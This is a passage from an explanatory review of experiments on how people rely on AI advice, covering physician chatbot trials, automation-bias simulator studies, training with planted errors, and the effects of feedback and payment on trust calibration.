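The trials in Pakistan show how trained physicians behave, but not what the training changed, because neither had an untrained comparison group. Researchers randomised only who could use the chatbot in the access trial, and Akhtar's registration of it, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025), required every participant to have completed at least ten hours of training beforehand. In the planted-error trial, they randomised only whether the recommendations contained errors, and the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) also specifies training for everyone.

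The 27.5-point gain can't be attributed to the course, because untrained physicians might have gained just as much from the chatbot. The trial's report nonetheless presents the result as underscoring a "critical need for AI education", and LUMS describes training in evaluating AI output as essential. The trial provides no evidence for either claim, though both may be true.

The 14-point loss doesn't prove that the course failed, either, because untrained physicians might have lost 25 points. Sánchez makes this point about the planted-error trial, which shows that physicians were still vulnerable to the errors after training but not whether training made them less vulnerable. The Estonian lesson was much shorter and its experiment was small, but that experiment provides better evidence about the effect of teaching because the researchers chose at random who read the lesson.

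Medical schools have begun to teach the subject without settling this question. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated it as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Every student attended the lecture, so the study can't show whether the lecture affected how many were misled.

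A third trial from Lahore randomised an aid that physicians used after their training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The course had evidently left room for improvement, but because half the recommendations were wrong, the physicians could have scored higher either by getting better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or by doubting all of them more.

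### American physicians without the course

An earlier American trial provides the nearest thing to an untrained comparison group. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians in late 2023 to use either GPT-4 with conventional resources or conventional resources alone. They gave the physicians no AI course and marked their answers to six vignettes with the same kind of scoring scheme that Qazi's group later used. GPT-4 made almost no difference to the physicians' median scores, which were 76% with it and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

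All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot. Goh and colleagues had refined their own prompt over several rounds, and they suggest that prompt wording may explain much of the chatbot's advantage when it worked alone. They propose training clinicians in prompting as one remedy.

Physicians gained 2 points from using a chatbot without a course and 27.5 points after taking one. This seems to support that proposal, but the trials differed in much more than training. The American physicians scored 74% without the chatbot, while the Pakistani physicians scored 42.6% and so had far more to gain. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* also reports a big gain from a low starting point. Students with a chatbot gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The Pakistani physicians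 also used a newer model, GPT-4o, and had 15 more minutes than the American physicians.

Everett, Bunning and their colleagues later obtained a clear gain on Goh's vignettes by changing how the chatbot worked. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), the physician and a customised GPT-4 analysed the case separately. The chatbot then set out where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

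| Trial | AI course | Without chatbot | With chatbot | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | No | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, chatbot's analysis first | No | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician's analysis first | No | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Access trial in Pakistan | Yes | 42.6% | 71.4% | 82.9% |

(The scores from Goh and colleagues are medians and the others are means.)

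Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system because physicians without AI and the chatbot alone both scored about the same as in the earlier trial. But their participants were also more used to chatbots. Twenty-seven of the 70 used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 8 of the 50 in Goh's trial.

Evidence on whether such familiarity helps is thin. In Goh's trial, physicians who used chatbots more than once a month gained about 5 points from GPT-4 and the rest gained nothing, but the difference could easily be due to chance. AcademicJobs reports the reverse in Pakistan, where physicians who seldom used language models gained more. We would expect that if the course worked by making up for inexperience, but also if infrequent users were weaker at diagnosis and so had more to gain.

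### A trial that could measure the course

Adding untrained physicians to the planted-error trial would largely show whether the course improves physicians' judgement or makes them reject AI. Researchers would recruit physicians who had not studied AI and randomly assign half to take the course before the trial and half to take it afterward. Within each half, they would again randomly assign some physicians to receive sound recommendations and others to receive some flawed ones.

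The planted-error trial found that trained physicians lose 14 points when they receive flawed advice. This design also needs the loss among untrained physicians. If they lost 25 points, the course would have made physicians more resistant to errors, and if they also lost 14, it would have made no difference. Scores in the groups given sound recommendations would show whether the course also did harm, because teaching blanket doubt should lower them.

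Two changes would make the result easier to interpret. First, physicians could record a diagnosis before seeing the recommendation, as in Chanda and colleagues' study, so that researchers could count both mistakes. Recording it first might change how physicians used the advice, but it would do so in every group. Second, the untrained half could take an equally long course on diagnosis without AI, since 20 hours of thinking about cases might improve anyone's scores.

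The share of flawed recommendations also matters, because doubt of any kind improves scores in a trial where half of them are wrong. In the bank-message example, blanket doubt left the woman with seven fewer correct decisions. If half of the chatbot's 100 answers had been wrong, she would have made between four and five more correct decisions, and if only ten had been wrong, 11 fewer. Blanket doubt would do less good in a real clinic than this calculation implies, because a physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis doesn't always find the right one. A trial meant to guide practice should include errors about as often as the chatbot makes them.

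Such a trial would have to be larger. Qazi's group planned to enroll about 50 physicians, enough to detect an 8-point difference between two groups. Detecting that one such difference is 8 points larger than another takes roughly four times as many physicians, or about 200, if each receives only one kind of advice.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object to treating errors like those in the planted-error trial as a weakness specific to AI, since wrong information from a colleague misleads physicians too. Sánchez describes a supporting experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. If the label makes so little difference, a course that mainly teaches physicians to distrust AI may address the wrong problem, because they may need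 to get better at weighing advice from any source.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the right response to advice depends on how accurate the physician is compared with the AI, and on whether the two make different errors. These conditions can combine in four ways.

Suppose an AI diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and a physician working alone diagnoses 60 correctly. If the physician is also wrong about all 20 patients the AI gets wrong, overruling it will never correct an error. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she will diagnose 12 of those 20 patients correctly, so together they could in principle get 92 right. But she will also be wrong about 32 patients the AI gets right, so if she overrules it whenever they disagree, only 60 diagnoses will be correct. Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if she can identify the disagreements in which she is more likely than not to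 be right.

Suppose instead that the physician gets 80 right and the AI gets 60. If the AI is wrong in every case she gets wrong, its advice is useless to her. If its errors are unrelated to hers, it can correct up to 12 of her 20 mistakes. In that case, she should treat its advice as a second opinion and change her mind only when good evidence supports it.

The access trial is an example of a more accurate AI whose errors differ from the physician's. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high as physicians working without it, yet LUMS reports that physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. The chatbot's better average is a reason to follow it in general. But if a physician sees a warning sign in a patient's history that the chatbot's answer doesn't mention, she has specific evidence that it overlooked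 something and should trust her own judgement more. A course could teach physicians to look for such omissions, which a general warning would not do.

Overruling the AI without such evidence is harmful when the AI is more accurate than the physician. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, reports that where AI alone did better than humans, adding a human to double-check its work made the results significantly worse.

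The planted-error trial is harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately changed the chatbot's accuracy. Physicians who expected it to be as good as the original GPT-4o had reason to defer to it, and knowing its general record could not have helped them identify the three altered answers. Even so, those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, far above the 42.6% scored by physicians without a chatbot in the access trial. The cases and participants were different, so this doesn't prove that half-wrong advice was better than none. But the planted-error trial had no group without a chatbot, so its 14-point loss shows only how physicians given flawed advice compared with those given sound advice.

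## Practice on a system that fails

In the Lahore trial, researchers planted errors in a chatbot's advice to test physicians who had already finished their training. Trainers can also plant errors during the training, so that people work with a faulty aid before they have to depend on one.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

Psychologists in Berlin studied this kind of practice using the simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues describe. When a part failed, the automated aid usually raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. They also did two smaller jobs at the same time.

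*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which some trainees received wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during practice, while others were only told that the aid might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent, which is when they would need to notice a fault it had missed.

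Bahner and colleagues then tested practice with missed alarms. They taught 24 engineering students to find and repair faults by hand in a session of about four hours, and introduced the aid on another day. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid also missed two of the ten practice faults for half the students, but worked perfectly for the rest. In the 100-minute test after practice, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

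| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

The groups were tiny, but the difference between them at the first missed fault was large enough that it probably wasn't due to chance. It had disappeared by the second missed fault, apparently because the students who had only read a warning had by then experienced a failure too. Practice therefore mainly protected students against the first failure, which is still valuable in a job where that failure could be a disaster.

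The practice had no effect on how students handled the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, and both usually followed the wrong diagnosis. The practice had made students more alert to the kind of failure they had met, but not suspicious of the aid as a whole. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function people will rely on.

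Another simulator experiment had a similar result after a longer delay. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they all encountered both kinds of failure, and those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to errors when the aid misdiagnosed a fault.

Receiving a wrong diagnosis seems to help people resist the next one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students use a similar aid after two days of practice and testing. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, everyone received a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had already received a wrong diagnosis followed this one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

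The early failure also led students to check more. Among the students who saw twenty correct diagnoses, those who had met the failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify them, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference lasted the whole two hours, even though trust in the aid partly recovered. But only eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Five of the eleven had looked at every relevant reading.

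The Berlin experiments provide less evidence about under-reliance. Bahner and colleagues counted missed faults and wrong repairs, but not correct diagnoses that students rejected. However, the students had readings that could show whether a diagnosis was correct. A student who doubts a correct diagnosis and checks it against the readings will normally accept it, so her doubt slows her down but doesn't cause a mistake. The delay may be small, since Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the students took.

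### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic. According to its abstract, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and simple practice cannot overcome complacency, the failure to monitor automation closely enough. Manzey also co-wrote both Berlin papers, so the disagreement is not between rival laboratories.

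The Berlin results support the claim about instructions. Bahner and colleagues told every student to cross-check the aid, and most of those given only this instruction overlooked the first fault the aid missed. In Skitka's study, students told they had to check the gauges still followed more than half of the wrong recommendations.

Whether the claim about training is right depends on what "prevented" means. Training didn't eliminate automation bias in Berlin, where two of the eleven students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test. But the practice made students much less likely to overlook it, and Skitka's lesson about typical errors also led students to follow fewer wrong recommendations. As for "simple practice", more hours with an aid that works are very different from practice with one that fails.

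### Debugging an AI's explanations

The Berlin students knew how to diagnose a fault by hand and had the readings to do it. People who receive advice from a machine-learning model often can't check it this way. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), a study at Delft University of Technology, tested practice with failures in this harder setting.

In one study, researchers analysed the answers of 234 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. For each of ten reviews, people gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict with the ten words that had most influenced it highlighted, and gave a final answer. Then 177 of them debugged the AI on eight more reviews. They judged whether each verdict was right and corrected highlights that seemed misleading, then learned whether the verdict was right and which corrections they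 had missed. The other 57 judged eight reviews as before, without feedback. Everyone then judged another ten reviews.

The AI was right about 80% of the reviews in the two main sets but only half of those in the debugging exercise. The researchers chose the lower figure to encourage a critical attitude without revealing how accurate the AI really was. They also varied the order of the exercise, so that one group started with reviews where the AI's verdicts were wrong and its highlights unhelpful.

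| | All who debugged: before | All who debugged: after | Worst cases first: before | Worst cases first: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 36% | 39% | 41% | 39% |
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |

Before the exercise, people were almost as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Afterwards, they rejected right advice more often and were no better at resisting wrong advice. The figures for wrong advice are rough because each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice in each set of ten.

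The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, and He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses put people off it. This explanation is less certain because changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the people who debugged and the comparison group, who did not, or between the different orders. Some of the decline may also be due to tiredness, since the study took people an average of 51 minutes. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that debugging helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

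There was little reason to expect a lesson about failure to help these people. Across the whole experiment, they estimated that the AI had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. They needed to trust it more, but the exercise showed them an AI that was wrong half the time. It also gave them few clues about when the AI would be wrong. He and colleagues deliberately paired helpful and unhelpful highlights equally often with right and wrong verdicts, so the quality of the highlights didn't indicate whether the verdict was right. People could compare the highlights with a set of guidelines on how fake reviews tend to read, but they had only eight examples to learn from.

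The self-assessment tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing*, also from Delft, had similar limits. It corrected people's mistakes on logic questions and showed them that the AI could be wrong, but the improvement in how well they relied on it was too small to be statistically significant. The researchers suspect that people who had underrated themselves learned how good they were and came to think they were better than the AI, which would explain why they relied on it less well afterwards.

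### Teaching where a model is weak

Teaching people which cases an AI fails on can help them tell its good advice from its bad advice, because they can compare each new case with the description they were given. A general lesson that the AI fails can only make them more reluctant to accept its advice.

Suppose the chatbot in the bank-message example makes 15 of its 20 errors on 25 messages about parcel deliveries. If the woman learns only that it is wrong one time in five, her best policy may still be to accept every answer, which makes her right on 80 messages. If she learns about the deliveries, she can reject its answers on those 25 messages and accept the other 75. She then judges 85 messages correctly, five more than by accepting everything, though she still accepts five wrong answers and rejects ten right ones.

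*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a method for choosing examples for such a lesson. The method assumes that people facing a new case recall similar cases from training and do what worked there, or fall back on their old habits if nothing similar comes to mind. It picks examples one at a time, each being the one that should prevent the most further mistakes if people apply its lesson to similar cases. Under this model, a local lesson changes what people do in cases similar to the taught examples, but not elsewhere. The Berlin students behaved somewhat like this when missed alarms made them watch the system more closely without changing how they treated diagnoses.

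The researchers tested the method with online workers and an AI that answered questions about written passages. In training, workers answered a question and then saw how they and the AI had done. They also saw what similar questions had in common, and wrote down a lesson about whether to trust the AI on them. Only about half of the trained workers correctly identified where the AI went wrong. Those workers did better on the later test questions, but the others did not get the same benefit. Some of this difference may reflect ability or effort, since the workers who found the pattern were probably more careful to begin with.

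Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to spare people this detective work. Onboarding is their name for training before people start to use a system. They first collect people's answers without the AI, and separately record when people with access to the AI choose to use its answer. An algorithm then looks for groups of similar cases in which a simple rule, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it", would improve on what people do already. If every mistake counts equally, the value of a rule is

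mistakes people make now − mistakes they would make by following the rule

summed over the cases in the group. For example, if the AI gets 40 of 100 night-time pictures wrong, people alone get 20 wrong and everyone currently follows the AI, the rule "ignore the AI at night" is worth 20 fewer mistakes. If people already ignore it at night, the rule is worth nothing and the algorithm won't teach it. Because a rule can also tell people to use the AI, the method can correct under-reliance as well as over-reliance. Finally, a language model describes each group in words, and the algorithm finds counterexamples to sharpen the description.

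Onboarding raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy pictures taken from a car. Everyone saw a card describing how well people and the AI performed, so the gain should come from more than knowing the AI's overall record. If the task was only to say whether a traffic light was present, every wrong final answer came from accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice, so these mistakes combined must have become rarer. But accuracy alone doesn't show which kind fell, or whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong rather than moving to a more suitable threshold for accepting it.

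The method did not help on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Onboarding had no effect, and showing people the rules as recommendations without onboarding made them do worse. One possible reason is that people can see at once that a picture is dark or blurred, while the questions an AI gets wrong may have no such obvious mark, so people may not recognise when a rule applies.

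Simpler, narrower lessons may sometimes be enough. *Knowing About Knowing* cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief session taught people that a model may perform differently on different kinds of data. The session reduced their over-reliance on the model when the data differed from its training data.

### When the model changes

A lesson about an AI's weak spots can go out of date. Mozannar and colleagues noted in their 2021 paper that people have to revise their picture of an AI whenever it changes, but the researchers kept the AI they studied fixed throughout.

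Suppose a new version of the woman's chatbot gets 90 of 100 messages right instead of 80. It now makes two errors on the 25 messages about deliveries and eight on the other 75. If she still rejects its answers on deliveries and accepts the rest, she judges 69 messages correctly, down from 85. She now accepts eight of its ten wrong answers (80%) and 67 of its 90 right ones (74%), so she is slightly more likely to accept an answer if it is wrong. If she had never had the lesson and accepted every answer, she would have judged 90 correctly.

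General doubt is less sensitive to such changes. With the acceptance rates from the earlier example, 75% for right answers and 36% for wrong ones, the woman would score about 73 with the old version and about 74 with the new one, wherever the errors moved. Learning where a system fails is therefore much better than general doubt while the lesson is accurate, but it can be worse once the lesson is outdated.

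Retraining people after each update would solve this, and the automated method makes retraining less work because nobody has to write the lessons by hand. The method still needs new answers from the updated AI on examples with known solutions. The researchers could reuse the record of how people perform alone, but they would need a new record of when people follow the AI, because anyone who took the first course now has different habits. The second course would have to undo some of what the first one taught, such as the woman's distrust of answers about deliveries.

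A habit of checking is more likely to remain useful after an update than a list of weak spots. The Berlin students who looked at the tank levels and flow rates could catch a wrong diagnosis whichever fault it concerned, and the same readings would have revealed a newer aid's errors. Similarly, the woman could check where a link leads, whatever the message is about. People who have no such check can find out that the weak spots have changed only if they later learn which answers were wrong.

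## Feedback and payment for correct answers

Feedback after each decision shows people whether their answer and the AI's advice were right. They can then raise or lower their trust in the AI without needing a new lesson. Paying them for correct answers gives them a reason to use that information.

Most experiments on AI advice give participants no feedback on how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies, only six of which gave such feedback. People may therefore use AI advice less well in these experiments than they would in a job where they see the results of their decisions.

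### Learning from an assistant's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from a chatbot's record how far to trust it. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and the students got 49% right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", GPT-4.5, and could change their answers.

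The researchers set the assistant's accuracy by telling it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer all four times with one group of students, twice with a second group and never with a third. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student's first answer and was right about half the time. All the students had read that the assistant might be wrong and that they should think critically.

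When the always-right assistant disagreed with students, they accepted its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. Acceptance fell from 77% to 54% for the assistant that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong.

In the fifth conversation, acceptance of the always-wrong assistant's answer went back up to 61%, probably because the researchers had chosen a question on which each student felt unsure. Students' average confidence in their first answer was 21% on that question, compared with 91% on the earlier ones. The researchers estimate that about 40% of such unsure students would have switched by chance, so an assistant with four known failures still had some influence.

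The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. Their reliance did not change over the conversations, and in the last one they accepted answers from the assistant that was always wrong as often as from the one that was always right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment without feedback, also found no overall sign that people learned as they received more AI recommendations.

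Jones and colleagues ran their first two experiments at different times, so in the third, which had 420 students, they randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. To make students less likely to give way on the last question, they used the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer on this question. The table shows how often students accepted the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

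| Experiment | Correct answers shown | Assistant always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the third experiment, feedback more than halved acceptance of the wrong answer among students whose assistant had always been wrong. But it increased acceptance among students whose assistant had always been right. With feedback, 67% of them gave up a correct answer they were almost sure of, compared with 38% without it. The groups had only about 50 students each, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

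Unlike a warning, feedback can lower people's threshold for accepting advice as well as raise it. Deferring to an assistant with a perfect record was reasonable. Across the experiments, people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

### An average for the assistant, not an eye for its errors

Students seem to have learned how often the assistant was right, but not how to tell when it was wrong. In the last conversation of the first experiment, students whose assistant had always been right until then accepted 96% of its wrong answers. Across all three groups, students accepted 76% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on the question discussed was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

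The third experiment provides more direct evidence because some students had no conversation and saw only a message claiming which answer was correct, without reasons. With feedback, 25% of them accepted the last, wrong message after four right ones, compared with 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. These messages contained no argument to examine, so the students could have learned only how reliable the source was. The assistant's record did not affect acceptance significantly more in conversations than with bare messages.

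People did catch some individual errors on questions they knew something about. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, students accepted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% confident in their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one percentage point.

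Students who caught these errors became warier of the assistant only when feedback confirmed the errors. In the second experiment, students rejected many of the always-wrong assistant's early answers but still accepted its last one 89% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

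Feedback also didn't tell students why the assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, students with the always-wrong assistant thought it was about equally likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. It had been instructed to mislead them, which calls for more caution than honest mistakes do, because such an assistant could mislead people even on questions it can answer.

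In these experiments, feedback mostly reduced trust that had started high. The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and gave feedback to all participants, who were American adults recruited online. When GPT-5 disagreed with them in the first conversation, they accepted its answer 83% of the time. In the last conversation, they accepted it 90% of the time if it had always been right, but only 55% if it had been right half the time. As in the business-school experiment, people lost trust after seeing errors, but here the loss was justified, because an assistant that is right half the time on questions with two possible answers is no better than guessing.

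### Payment and feedback on puzzles people can solve

Jones and colleagues' students could seldom work out the answers themselves, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that most people can solve if they stop to think. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

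People with access to AI could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and then accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

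The third experiment, with 450 people, tested feedback and payment as a remedy. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was correct. The others got neither. Everyone also solved one randomly chosen puzzle without AI. The acceptance rates in the table, and the d′ and threshold c calculated from them, cover only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

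| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| d′ for advice | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Threshold (c) | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| Puzzles solved with AI available | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also accepted slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong rather than simply more wary of all advice.

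With AI available, people with payment and feedback did better than the others, by about 13 percentage points when its answer was right and 15 when it was wrong. They can't have done so by learning the chatbot's record. It was right half the time, at random, so its average accuracy gave no clue about any particular answer. A better explanation is that they worked harder on the puzzles, since someone who has solved a puzzle can see whether the chatbot's answer is right. This fits their results on the puzzle without AI, where they did about 22 points better than the others.

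The gain in d′ therefore partly reflects people doing better at the task itself, like the d′ of the person who never opens the chatbot. The gain is still real, and may be the most useful kind when people can check an answer by working it out. But it would probably not help with questions they can't solve however hard they try.

Even with payment and feedback, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw. They solved about as many puzzles with the chatbot as without it, but half of its answers were wrong, and a more accurate chatbot would have helped more.

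Shaw and Nave did not separate payment from feedback, so either could have produced most of the improvement. Payment alone led people to give more correct answers in the experiments on film details. Feedback without payment changed how much the students in Jones and colleagues' study relied on the assistant. An experiment with four groups, given payment, feedback, both or neither, would show how much each contributes.

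### Fifty rounds of feedback on a harder task

Feedback and payment together did much less in an experiment where people could not check the advice by thinking harder. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether individual Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and weekly hours. After ten practice cases, people judged 40 more and could earn a bonus for correct answers. Every group found out after each case whether their decision was right. The groups differed in the help they got from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

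| Help from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

People who saw only the predictions did no better than the 80% they would have scored by accepting every prediction. The paper's statistical models imply that they accepted about 93% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but what they gained by rejecting wrong predictions only made up for what they lost by rejecting right ones. Because everyone got feedback, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

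The last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They had a clue about each case, which a record of past results doesn't provide. The clue could also mislead, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases so that the AI's stated confidence was high in half of its errors. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw the stated confidence had about 40% lower odds of following a wrong prediction when that confidence was low, but nearly three times the odds when it was high.

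### One AI, several tasks

If feedback mainly teaches people an average, it matters which tasks they apply it to, because the same person may use a chatbot for one task it does well and another it does poorly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people carry what they have learned from one task to the next.

The 240 participants used what they believed was a single AI for three tasks of ten questions each, making 7,200 decisions in total. The AI's prepared answers were right 30% of the time on spotting grammar errors, 60% on planning a day's travel and 90% on questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, before seeing the AI's answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely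 the AI was to be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. In this experiment, it gives

change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (weight of first belief + number of answers seen)

where the result is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a woman starts out thinking that the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. If its first answer is wrong, her estimate should fall by 70 ÷ 11, or about 6 points. The researchers worked out how firmly people held their first beliefs by asking what they would think after one right or one wrong answer. People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribes.

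A bad experience can have a larger effect on behaviour, at least briefly. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people who were given feedback generally came to rely more on the AI over time. But right after a particular bad experience with its advice, the weight they gave the advice fell by about 0.2, while people without feedback showed no drop.

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. Part of this link could come from optimists rating the AI highly throughout, but the AI's accuracy in the previous task also predicted the new rating when the researchers left earlier ratings out of the analysis. Because the researchers varied the order of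 tasks, this suggests that people's experience in one task affected their rating in the next.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. An AI that does one task badly may well be worse at others, so its record on one task is some evidence of how it will do on another. The carry-over was misleading here because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task.

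Training in doubt could cause this kind of transfer as a side effect. Suppose a lesson on the AI's grammar mistakes lowers someone's opinion of it by 40 points. Her opinion might then be 12 to 16 points lower when she starts the picture questions, although the AI gets 90% of those right. People in the experiment let the AI answer less often when they thought it was less accurate, so she would probably rely on it too little. Feedback on the new task would correct her opinion slowly, and without feedback it might not change at all.

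The Berlin students' wariness of missed alarms did not spread to diagnoses in this way, perhaps because the students could check particular readings. Biswas and colleagues' participants had to choose before seeing the AI's answer, so they could rely only on their general opinion of it. Teaching people a specific check may therefore cause less unwanted transfer than lowering their opinion of the system.

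### When work provides useful feedback

In these experiments, people learned the truth within moments of deciding. Biswas and colleagues give examples of real tasks with similarly quick feedback, including code that either runs or fails, mathematics, data cleaning and searches with sources the user can open. A programmer may learn in an afternoon where a coding assistant tends to go wrong.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary or career advice comes late. By the time a pension fund does badly, its owner may have forgotten what the chatbot said, and a newer model with different weaknesses may have replaced the chatbot. Many results also have several causes, so an applicant who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's advice on her cover letter was bad. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studied a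 version of this problem, in which players took recommendations from several AI advisors throughout a game and learned only their final score. A poor score could result from bad recommendations by any of the advisors or from the player's own mistakes.

Feedback must also be accurate, so it has to come from a source that is more reliable than the AI and independent of it. The chatbot itself doesn't qualify, and neither does a colleague who consulted it. In a hospital, the diagnosis on file may be the one the AI suggested, so checking the AI against the files would make it look more accurate than it is. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never have an agreed answer to check against.

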